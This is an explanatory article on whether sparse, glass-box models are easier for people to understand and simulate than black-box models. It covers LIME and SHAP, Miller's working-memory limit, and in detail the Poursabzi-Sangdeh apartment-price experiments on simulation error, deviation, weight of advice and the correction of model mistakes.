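# Are Sparse, Glass-Box Models Easier for People to Understand and Simulate than Black-Box Models?

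## What sparse and glass-box models are, and how understanding is tested

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then uses to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to judge credit risk, and courts use them in decisions about bail. The facts a model uses about each case are called its features. Many researchers hold that a model with few features and visible workings is easier to understand than a large or hidden one, and that people who understand a model use it better. Testing these beliefs requires experiments with people. Most of those experiments use tabular data, where each case is a row in a table and each column has a plain meaning, such as income or number of bathrooms. The experiments rarely use more than ten features.

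### One loan application, four models

Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 a year and owes $30,000. (The applicant and the models in this example are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. For example, a bank might score applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, in thousands of dollars, and lend when the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $30,000 scores 50 − 60 = −10, so the bank refuses the loan.

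A decision tree is a branching series of tests. This one first checks whether the applicant's debt is above $25,000. Applicants with more debt than that get the loan only if they earn more than $60,000, while the rest need to earn more than $30,000. Our applicant owes more than $25,000 and earns no more than $60,000, so the answer is again no.

A rule set is a collection of if-then rules. For example, one rule could be to lend if the debt is at most $25,000 and the income is above $30,000, and another to lend if the income is above $60,000, with everyone else refused. The applicant meets neither rule, so the loan is refused. These two rules give the same answer as the tree for every possible applicant, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that any decision tree can be converted into rules in this way. Rule sets for real credit data can be nearly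 as short. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes a set of two rules for data on around 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. The second rule requires only low debt and no credit inquiries in the past two years, and the two rules together predict repayment with 71% accuracy.

A neural network sends the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear step (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Even a network that takes only income and debt, with two layers of fifty units each, has 2,751 adjustable numbers. It may well refuse the same applicant, but none of those numbers stands for anything a loan officer could name.

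### Explaining the network afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate method. The experiments mostly use two such methods, LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. Applied to the loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the network and records the outputs. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies most like the applicant. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the network f in the neighbourhood π of this one case, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by its number of non-zero weights. The result is a surrogate, a simple model shown in place of a complex one, and it holds only near this case. In the paper's example, a model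 diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the actual output among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each share is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. If the average applicant earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, the average score is 20. Our applicant's income contributes −10 and the debt −20, which brings the score to −10, the model's actual output. In a network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the results.

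The shares add up exactly to the output, but for a network they don't show how the output would change if the applicant paid off some debt. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that if an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also reproduce the outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, a surrogate built on race could imitate the model fairly well, but would then give defendants a reason the model never used. Rudin recommends building glass-box models from the start, and disputes the common belief that this usually reduces accuracy. Lundberg and Lee partly agree. They call a simple model its own best explanation,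 but offer SHAP for models too complex for that.

### Few features and visible workings are separate properties

The loan formula above is sparse, and if the bank publishes it, it is also a glass box. If the bank keeps the weights secret, the model still has only two features, but it is a black box to the applicant. A formula with eight features and published weights is a glass box but not sparse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied these two properties separately in experiments on apartment prices. They randomly assigned people to a model with two or eight features, and independently to a version with its weights shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

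Rudin points out that a "black box" can be a model too complicated for anyone to comprehend or one that is proprietary, like COMPAS, the tool that many American courts use to estimate the chance of rearrest. Publishing a secret two-feature formula would let people understand it, but publishing the bank's network would help little, because people couldn't make sense of its 2,751 numbers.

Trees and rule lists can also become too large for people to follow. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) notes that a complete tree with h levels of tests contains 2^h separate rules, so a tree with two levels has four rules and one with ten has 1,024. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about linear models, since no user can be expected to follow a prediction based on hundreds of weights, even if the user can inspect every weight. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016)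 concluded that linear models, rules and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

What to count depends on whether someone is checking the whole model or a single decision. The ten-level tree has 1,024 routes, but any one applicant follows only one of them and meets ten tests, so auditing the whole tree is a much bigger job than checking one refusal. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure single decisions. One version of their measure is the fewest features that must change to typical values before the decision flips. If a bank refuses someone only for having no credit history, the answer is one, however many features the model has. In another of their examples, a renter with a high-school education wants to borrow more than $10,000. No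 single change is enough, but having a mortgage instead of renting, together with a smaller loan, changes the applicant from high risk to low. They find that many models with a large number of features still make decisions that depend on very few, which helps a refused applicant much more than it helps an auditor.

Models that use the same features can be written in different notations. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presents a seven-feature model of loan default as an equation with fractional exponents, a sentence describing features as high or low, a scorecard, and a tally. The scorecard gives five points each for high interest received and low total payment, gives fewer for the other five conditions, and flags a default at 11 points out of 17. The tally flags anyone who meets six of the seven conditions. These two versions can disagree about the same borrower. Someone who meets the two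 five-point conditions and has a high income (one point) reaches the scorecard's threshold of 11 but isn't flagged by the tally, because they meet only three conditions.

### Simulatability, and who does the testing

Lipton calls the strictest kind of transparency simulatability. A person should be able to take in the entire model at once and, given the inputs and the weights, work through every step to the output in a reasonable time, though what counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement. Lipton separates this from decomposability, a weaker test that requires each part of a model to make sense on its own. A weight can be readable and still fail that test. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. The seven-feature loan model has a similar problem, because its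 prediction of default rises with income, a rule that anybody can apply but that is harder to make sense of.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of testing such claims into three levels:

- Application-grounded tests put real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help.
- Human-grounded tests keep the human beings but simplify the task, so that lay people can take part.
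- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. A researcher counts leaves or non-zero weights and treats the count as a stand-in for understanding.

The third kind of test takes by far the fewest resources. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods considered interpretable across 216 datasets, with sparsity and tree size as proxies for interpretability. They say they used proxies because many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this kind of test once experiments with people have shown that the proxy works. The experiments in the sections below mostly try to supply that missing evidence, and nearly all of them are human-grounded.

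Two tasks recur in these experiments. In forward simulation, a participant sees a case and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Given the linear loan model and a second applicant who earns $70,000 and owes $30,000, the correct answer is a score of 10 and a loan. In counterfactual simulation, the participant reasons about a change to the case. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, the participant has to find a change that would alter the output. For example, cutting the first applicant's debt to $25,000 would have got the loan approved, since 50 − 50 = 0. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used an easier version, in which the experimenter names the change and the participant judges whether it alters the outcome.

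Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability, and that some researchers measure how far a participant's guess is from the model's output while others count correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A participant who always guesses slightly too high does well on the first measure but may do badly on the second.

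### Predicting a model, trusting it, using it and correcting it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. They treat it as a latent property that links design choices to people's behaviour. Designers control the number of features, whether the weights are visible and the screen layout. Researchers observe whether people can predict the model's output, how closely they follow it and whether they notice when it is wrong. On this view, calling a model interpretable is a judgement about how people behave when they use it, and a design change may improve one kind of behaviour while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

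A loan officer who can compute the score of −10 perfectly may still overrule the model too often, or never. Researchers usually measure how closely people follow a model by deviation, the distance between the model's prediction and the person's own final estimate. A small deviation is desirable when the model is more accurate than the person, but when the model has made a serious mistake, it means the person has accepted that mistake. Before collecting any data, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered the prediction that people would simulate and follow a clear two-feature model most closely. They did not predict whether such a model would make people better or worse at correcting its mistakes. Someone who understands a model might be better able to correct it, or might be more inclined to go along with it.

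Catching an error also takes knowledge that the model doesn't contain. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because those patients had received more aggressive care, so using the model to decide who gets that care would have been dangerous. A person can simulate the asthma effect with arithmetic alone but needs medical knowledge to recognize the problem. Making the effect visible helps because a doctor can then notice it and object. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

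Trust is harder to define, and Lipton lists several meanings. If it means confidence that a model performs well, good test results should be enough, and nobody needs to understand the model. It can also mean feeling at ease with a familiar mechanism, which may serve no practical purpose. Or it can mean being willing to hand over control, which should depend on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

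People may score well on forward simulation while misunderstanding how the model works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify time-series plots with highlighted regions. They practised on 20 plots with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had relied on, though this finding deserves some caution because it came from an exploratory analysis. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no more reliable, as they tracked accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct.

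### Miller's limit

The usual argument for small models is that working memory can hold only a few things during a task. Rudin justifies sparsity by claiming that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, and Sun and colleagues make the same argument. The number comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven*, which reviewed experiments in which people repeated lists they had just heard. They could repeat about seven items for many kinds of material, ranging from roughly nine binary digits to five short English words.

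The items in Miller's limit are chunks, units that a person has learned to treat as one thing, and a chunk can hold a lot. With practice, a telegraph operator who at first heard separate dots and dashes comes to hear words. Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. Miller suspected that the sevens found in different experiments were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" and did not have a common cause.

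It is unclear, then, how to count the items in a loan model. The seven-feature scorecard fits the limit if only features count, but including a direction and a point value for each feature, plus the threshold, brings the total to 22. An experienced lender might group several of these items into one idea, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a user's expertise to change the "cognitive chunks" in this way. Psychologists have not agreed on the limit either. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a long dispute between theories that give working memory about four slots and theories in which any number of items share one limited resource, so that each item is remembered less precisely as more are added.

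Miller's subjects also heard each list only once, whereas a reader with a printed rule set can look back at it and needs memory mainly for the running total or their place among the branches. This remaining demand on memory is a reason to expect smaller models to be easier, but it doesn't establish the size at which they become easy. Lage and colleagues remark that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, but they think only experiments can show how sparse a model should be between those extremes. The answer may differ between readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts might prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms things they already know.

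## Apartment prices: predicting the model and following its advice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. "Manipulating" in the paper's title means that the team varied the number of features and whether the weights were visible, not that it deceived people. The team registered its hypotheses before each experiment, so it could not choose the main comparisons afterwards.

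### Same predictions, different displays

The participants were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 1,250 of them estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City. The screen listed eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance to the subway, and distance to a school.

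Four of the five groups also had a model to help them. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden ("clear" or "black box" in the study's terms), with one group for each combination. The two-feature model used the two most predictive features, number of bathrooms and square footage. The fifth group had no model and served as a baseline. Each group had about 250 people.

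Both models were short linear formulas, but people in the black-box groups had no reason to think their model was linear rather than, say, a neural network. They did know which features it used, because arrows on the screen ran from those features into a box labelled "model".

To make the two models' predictions match, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first fitted the two-feature model to sales from 2013 to 2015 and rounded its weights. For the eight-feature model, they kept the same constant and weights for bathrooms and square footage, and fitted only the other six weights. Each model explains 82% of the variance in prices. They also rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and, for the main comparisons, used only apartments on which the rounded predictions agreed. From these, they chose apartments that fairly represented the model's accuracy, with errors ranging from about $500,000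 too low to $300,000 too high.

Each session began with instructions and a question to check that the participant knew how many features the model used. In the glass-box groups, the instructions also explained the formula in plain English. In the training phase, participants went through ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price, which let them judge how good the model was.

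In the testing phase, participants saw twelve new apartments and got no feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. They rated their confidence at each step. The last two apartments had odd layouts that the model overpriced, and people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the more extreme of the two errors. The results below come from the other ten apartments.

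### The formula and the measures

The two-feature model is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The model gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which the screen showed as $1.0 million. The eight-feature model makes the same calculation and adds six more terms, which together lower the predicted price by $57,440 to $957,560. This also rounds to $1.0 million. The apartment sold for $925,000.

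Let m be the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at that prediction, u_a the participant's own estimate of the sale price, and a the actual price. The study then uses these measures:

- Simulation error is |m − u_m|, and it shows how well the participant can predict the model.
- Deviation is |m − u_a|, and it shows how closely the participant follows the model.
- Prediction error is |a − u_a|, and it shows how good the participant's final answer is.

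Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million for this apartment, sees that it predicts $1.0 million, and then estimates the price at $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000, the deviation is $100,000 and the prediction error is $175,000.

### Visible weights helped only in the small model

These are the averages from the first experiment:

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
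| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glass box, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Glass box, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted, people simulated the glass-box two-feature model best, by a wide margin (p < 0.001 against the other three groups combined). Showing the weights cut the average simulation error by $74,000 for the two-feature model but raised it by $22,000 for the eight-feature model. So this experiment is not evidence that transparency in general makes a model easier to predict.

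The $22,000 increase is less certain than the $74,000 reduction. The paper tests the glass-box eight-feature group only against the other three groups combined, including the very accurate glass-box two-feature group. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the $22,000 gap at about two standard errors. That is fairly weak evidence on its own, but the second experiment found a gap in the same direction.

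People who saw eight weights could have predicted their model as well as the two-feature one by using only bathrooms, square footage and the constant, because the two formulas give the same rounded answer on all ten apartments. Participants had no way of knowing this. Presumably some tried to use all eight weights and made mistakes, while others gave up on calculating, but the experiment didn't record how people arrived at their guesses.

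Having fewer features also seems to have helped a little when the weights were hidden. The black-box groups' average errors were $206,000 with two features and $239,000 with eight. This makes sense because the arrows showed people in the two-feature group that they could ignore the other six facts on the screen, and the ten training examples gave them some idea of how bathrooms and square footage affected the price.

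Even the best group was far from simulating the model exactly. Someone who did the two-feature sum correctly every time would have missed the displayed predictions by about $27,000 on average because of rounding. The group's actual average error was $132,000, almost five times that, so at least some people who could see the whole formula must have been guessing roughly or getting the sum wrong. They had little financial reason to be careful, since everyone received a flat $2.50.

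New York prices may be so high that people elsewhere have no feel for them, which could have affected these results. The second experiment therefore divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to the US median, and scaled the weights to match, so that a bathroom added $35,000 and a square foot $100. With 750 new participants, the average simulation error was $12,000 for the two-feature glass box and $20,000 for the two-feature black box. With eight features, it was $26,000 for the glass box and $22,000 for the black box. Relative to the prices, these errors are nearly the same as in the first experiment.

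### People did not follow the simple model more closely

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow the glass-box two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature one. In the first experiment, people's predictions differed from the models' by an average of $155,000 and $151,000, respectively, and the gap between these averages was not significant (p = 0.5). The second experiment found no significant difference either (p = 0.63).

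The size of the experiment is not a good explanation for why it found no effect. The test statistic from the first experiment implies a standard error of about $6,000 for the difference between the two groups. If the simple model had brought people at least $15,000 closer to its predictions, the experiment would probably have detected it.

People would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. For the ten apartments listed in the paper's appendix, the predictions shown to participants missed the actual prices by about $165,000 on average. People with a model missed by $232,000 to $248,000, and people without one by $331,000. Any of the four versions therefore helped a lot, but participants got only a little over half of the improvement they could have had by copying the model's prediction every time.

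The version of the model people were given made much less difference to their accuracy. The four groups' prediction errors did not differ significantly in the first experiment (p = 0.06), though a later analysis found that the glass-box eight-feature group did somewhat worse than the others. That group also deviated most from the model. The gap in prediction error between the best and worst groups was $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average sale price, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues doubt that it matters in practice. The second experiment was similar, with average errors of $26,000 for the glass-box eight-feature group, $22,000 to $23,000 for the other groups with a model, and $31,000 for those without one.

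In the first experiment, people who used the glass-box two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people who used the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear in the second experiment, so it may not be a reliable effect. Still, the mismatch between what people reported and what they did is a reason to be careful with studies that measure trust only by asking people.

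### Measuring how far people move

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of influence. A person's final answer can be close to the model's because the model persuaded them, or because they already had a similar price in mind. The third experiment therefore added a measure called weight of advice, which psychologists use to study how people take advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Suppose the model predicts $1.0 million, and a participant starts at $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million. The weight of advice is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, meaning that the participant went three quarters of the way to the model. Another participant who starts at $1.1 million and stays there has the same deviation, $100,000, but a weight of advice of zero. The measure is undefined when the first estimate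 equals the model's prediction, so the analysis leaves those cases out.

It was harder than expected to get initial estimates that the model hadn't influenced. In a trial run, participants gave an initial estimate for an apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. People with the glass-box two-feature model soon started giving initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did, even though they hadn't yet seen the prediction for that apartment. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these people had learned the weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them to price new apartments.

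This complicated the experiment, but it may be one of the more useful properties of a sparse glass-box model. People seem to have learned something from the model that they could apply without looking at its answer. Weight of advice can therefore understate such a model's influence, because someone who has already learned its weights starts closer to its prediction and has less room to adjust.

The third experiment avoided the problem by collecting initial estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model. It had 1,000 new participants, used New York prices again and did not ask people to guess the model's prediction. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both glass-box models, 0.55 for the black box with two features and 0.60 for the black box with eight. The registered comparison, between the glass box with two features and the black box with eight, again showed no significant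 difference (p = 0.2).

The appendix reports a comparison that the main text does not discuss. It combines the groups according to whether people could see the model's weights. Those who could see them gave the model's advice more weight (p = 0.001) and ended up slightly closer to its predictions (p = 0.04). In the first experiment, however, the same comparison found that people who could see the weights ended up slightly further from the model's predictions (p = 0.016).

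The team had not preregistered these comparisons, and the effects are small, so they shouldn't be given much weight. But they suggest that showing people how a model works can make them slightly more or less likely to follow it, depending on the procedure. This is possibly because participants in the first experiment had compared the model's predictions with ten actual prices before the test began. Those in the third had never seen its predictions next to an actual price, and may have treated the visible formula as a sign of quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can examine this further.

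In the third experiment, another group saw the black-box eight-feature model's predictions labelled as coming from a "Human Expert". They gave the advice a weight of 0.61, almost the same as the 0.60 from people who saw the identical predictions labelled as a model's. Earlier work by the psychologist Jennifer Logg had found that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from a computer, at least when they know nothing about its quality.

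### Choosing whether to use a model at all

Everyone in the four model groups had to look at the model's prediction, but in practice people can often ignore a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that simple models might still improve decisions if people were more willing to adopt them.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested something similar. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and paid a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model calculates a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values. About half of the participants saw these curves. For the rest, the same model was a black box because its workings were hidden. Before making 20 predictions, some participants had to choose whether to use the model for all of them or rely on their own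 judgement.

Showing people the curves only modestly raised the share who chose the model, and the increase was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a clear effect. Only 180 of the participants faced the choice, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from transparency. The study also didn't test a version with fewer features, so it can't show whether a smaller model would have been more attractive. The results suggest that people who are reluctant to use a model may care more about being able to overrule it than about seeing how it works.

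### Limits of the apartment study

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested lay people using one kind of model, linear regression, in one domain. They expect that results could differ for experts such as doctors or data scientists, for decision trees or neural networks, and for tasks like sorting cases into categories. Each person also took part in only one short session. Someone who works with the same eight-feature formula for months might learn to simulate it well.

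People using the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that it didn't use, and may have thought it was leaving out something important. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts whether someone will go to the movies this week. However good the model is, you should ignore it if you know that the person has just broken a leg. Here the six extra facts would have added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, but nobody told the participants that. If they had known, they might have followed the two-feature model more closely, so the experiment may underestimate how closely people would follow a sparse model. But users of real decision aids often do have relevant information that the model lacks. Judges, for example, see how a defendant behaves in court.

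The particular features in each model may also have made people trust it less, regardless of how many there were. Some people may have found it strange that a model would include bathrooms but not bedrooms. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms but looks like a mistake on its own.

Finally, matching the predictions removed any difference in accuracy between the models. That was necessary for a fair test of the displays, but many designers have to choose between a smaller model and a larger, more accurate one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this is common in image and language processing. There, a smaller model that is only slightly easier to simulate might not offer much benefit, and none of these experiments measured the trade-off between accuracy and ease of simulation.

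## Apartment prices: noticing the model's mistakes

On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by copying the model. The experiments also included a few apartments that the model priced far too high. For these, it is usually good for a person's estimate to differ greatly from the model's.

When they designed the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues privately suspected that people who could see the model's weights would be better at correcting such errors. In three of the four experiments, those people were worse at it, at least for the strangest apartments. The other experiment found no difference.

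### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

Both versions of the model add $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom. That works for most apartments, presumably because those with more bathrooms also tend to be better in ways that square footage doesn't capture. But the formula doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the predicted price of a tiny apartment keeps rising as bathrooms take up more of its floor.

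The team used this flaw to design apartment 12, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. It would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 even though they leave less room to live in. The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960. Both predictions round to $1.5 million, so every group with a model saw the same price.

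The researchers invented Apartment 12 because the sales data contained no odd apartment on which both models made the same large mistake. It has no true price, so they can measure only how far people moved from the model's prediction. Still, the $1.5 million prediction is almost certainly too high, because the eight real one-bedroom apartments in the experiments sold for between $525,000 and $1.17 million.

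Apartment 11 is a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicts $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million, which appeared on the screen as $1.2 million and $1.1 million. The difference between the predictions rules out comparing how closely people followed the small and the large model, but it is still possible to compare people who saw the weights with people who didn't, and to check everyone's estimate against the sale price.

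The team put these two apartments last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, and lower trust could have affected the other ten answers.

### The first two experiments

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model barely corrected its prediction for apartment 12. In the first experiment, their average estimate was $1.48 million, against the model's $1.5 million. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Across the small and large models combined, people who could see the weights deviated less from the prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

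That difference in deviation is about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price, according to a rough calculation from the published analysis. It is smaller than the gaps between the group averages because deviation is the distance from the model's price, whether the answer is above or below it. For example, answers of $1.3 million and $1.7 million both deviate by $200,000.

The second experiment divided all prices by ten. Before running it, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered the opposite prediction, that visible weights would make people worse at correcting errors, especially on apartment 12. The result for apartment 12 matched this prediction (p < 0.001). The model's price was $150,000, and people with the two-feature glass box averaged $146,000, while the other groups with a model averaged between $122,000 and $136,000. The difference in deviation was about $7,000, a larger share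 of the price than in the first experiment. This result is better evidence than the first one because the team had predicted it.

The results for apartment 11 depend on the measure. In the first experiment, deviation hardly differed between people who saw the weights and people who didn't (p = 0.24), and in the second the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). But in both experiments, the final predictions of people who saw the weights were further from the actual sale price (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008).

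The two measures can disagree as they do here only if some estimates fell outside the range between the sale price of $649,000 and the model's prediction of $1.2 million. Within that range, each person's deviation and prediction error add up to $551,000, so a group with a larger error would have a smaller deviation. Outside it, the two can rise together. Answers of $1.0 million and $1.4 million are both $200,000 from the model's price, but they miss the sale price by $351,000 and $751,000. Most likely, more of the people who saw the weights priced the apartment even higher than the model did, in which case deviation failed to identify some of the worst answers.

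In both experiments, having any model made people less accurate at estimating apartment 11's sale price than having none (p < 0.001). People with a model corrected it somewhat, since they were more accurate than the model, but its prediction still seems to have pulled their estimates up.

### The gap disappears in the third experiment

In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before being introduced to the model, then saw a reminder of each estimate when they were shown the model's prediction. Showing the model's weights no longer made a significant difference to how far people deviated from its prediction for apartment 11 (p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (p = 0.85).

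The experiment was large enough that a gap of $37,000 on apartment 12 would probably have shown up, since the standard error of the difference was about $14,000. However, the results of the first and third experiments differ by only about two standard errors, so chance may explain part of the change.

Several things had changed at once. People no longer guessed what the model would predict, they had their own earlier estimate in front of them, and they had already looked at each apartment without a model on the screen. The training was also shorter, with three apartments instead of ten, and didn't include the model's predictions. The third experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

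### Anchoring and overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that could have worked together. One is anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it.

In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate of the price. For example, someone with the two-feature glass box who reaches apartment 12 does the sum, enters $1.5 million, and sees that the model predicts the same. They then have to name a price with their own $1.5 million still on the screen. Someone with a black box can't do the sum. They may notice the strange layout, assume that the model adjusts for it, and guess perhaps $1.1 million. When the model's $1.5 million appears, they still have their lower guess to go by. People in the black-box groups did make lower guesses, apparently because they assumed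 the model adjusted for the strange layout when it didn't.

On this account, simulating the model well causes the harm, because an accurate simulation of a bad prediction is a bad anchor. The account also explains the third experiment, where the number on the screen was an estimate that people had made before seeing any model, so it couldn't depend on whether they would later see the weights.

The other proposed cause is information overload. A screen full of weights may draw attention away from the apartment, so people don't notice that it has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mean visual overload, which affects what people notice on a display, not the limits of working memory that Miller studied. In the third experiment, people had already looked at every apartment on an uncluttered screen, so they had a better chance of spotting the odd ones.

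If clutter is the problem, people who saw eight weights should have corrected the model's price for apartment 12 least. If anchoring on a simulated price is the problem, people who saw two weights should have corrected it least, because they simulated the model best. In both experiments, the two-weight group stayed closest to the model's price, which favours anchoring. This evidence is modest, because the effect of showing the weights did not differ significantly between the small and large models (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13).

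As evidence for the overload explanation, the team points out that people who saw eight weights did worst on all three measures for the ordinary apartments. But the team found this pattern after looking at the data, and it shows only that eight weights are hard to use, not that people overlooked anything about the apartments.

### The fourth experiment: a warning

The fourth experiment removed the simulated price and tested whether pointing out the odd layout would close the gap. The team recruited 800 new participants, used New York prices and dropped the eight-feature model because the number of features hadn't seemed to matter much for catching errors. There is some reason to doubt this, since a result in the appendix shows that the number of features significantly affected how far people moved from the model on apartment 12 in the third experiment (p = 0.001).

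Half of the participants saw the two weights, and half saw a black box. Within each half, a random half would get a warning about the strange apartments. This made four groups of about 200 people. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Participants trained on five apartments, seeing the model's prediction, giving an estimate and then learning the sale price.
2. They priced five ordinary apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction straight away, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. Nobody had to guess the prediction first.
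3. They priced three more apartments in the same way. Two were strange, and an ordinary one-bedroom apartment came between them.

One of the strange apartments was the old apartment 12. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million, shown as $1.1 million. Half of the participants saw the two apartments in the opposite order.

The warning, in red, told people that the apartment had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", as an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues shows. A second line asked them to take this into account in their predictions.

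This time the analysis used the plain difference between a person's estimate and the model's prediction, so that estimates above the model's price no longer counted as corrections. These were the average estimates:

| Group | Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Glass box, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
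| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Glass box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

The warning brought people's estimates down for both apartments (p < 0.001). Without it, as before, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't, by $110,000 on each apartment (p < 0.001). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.10 for the smaller one).

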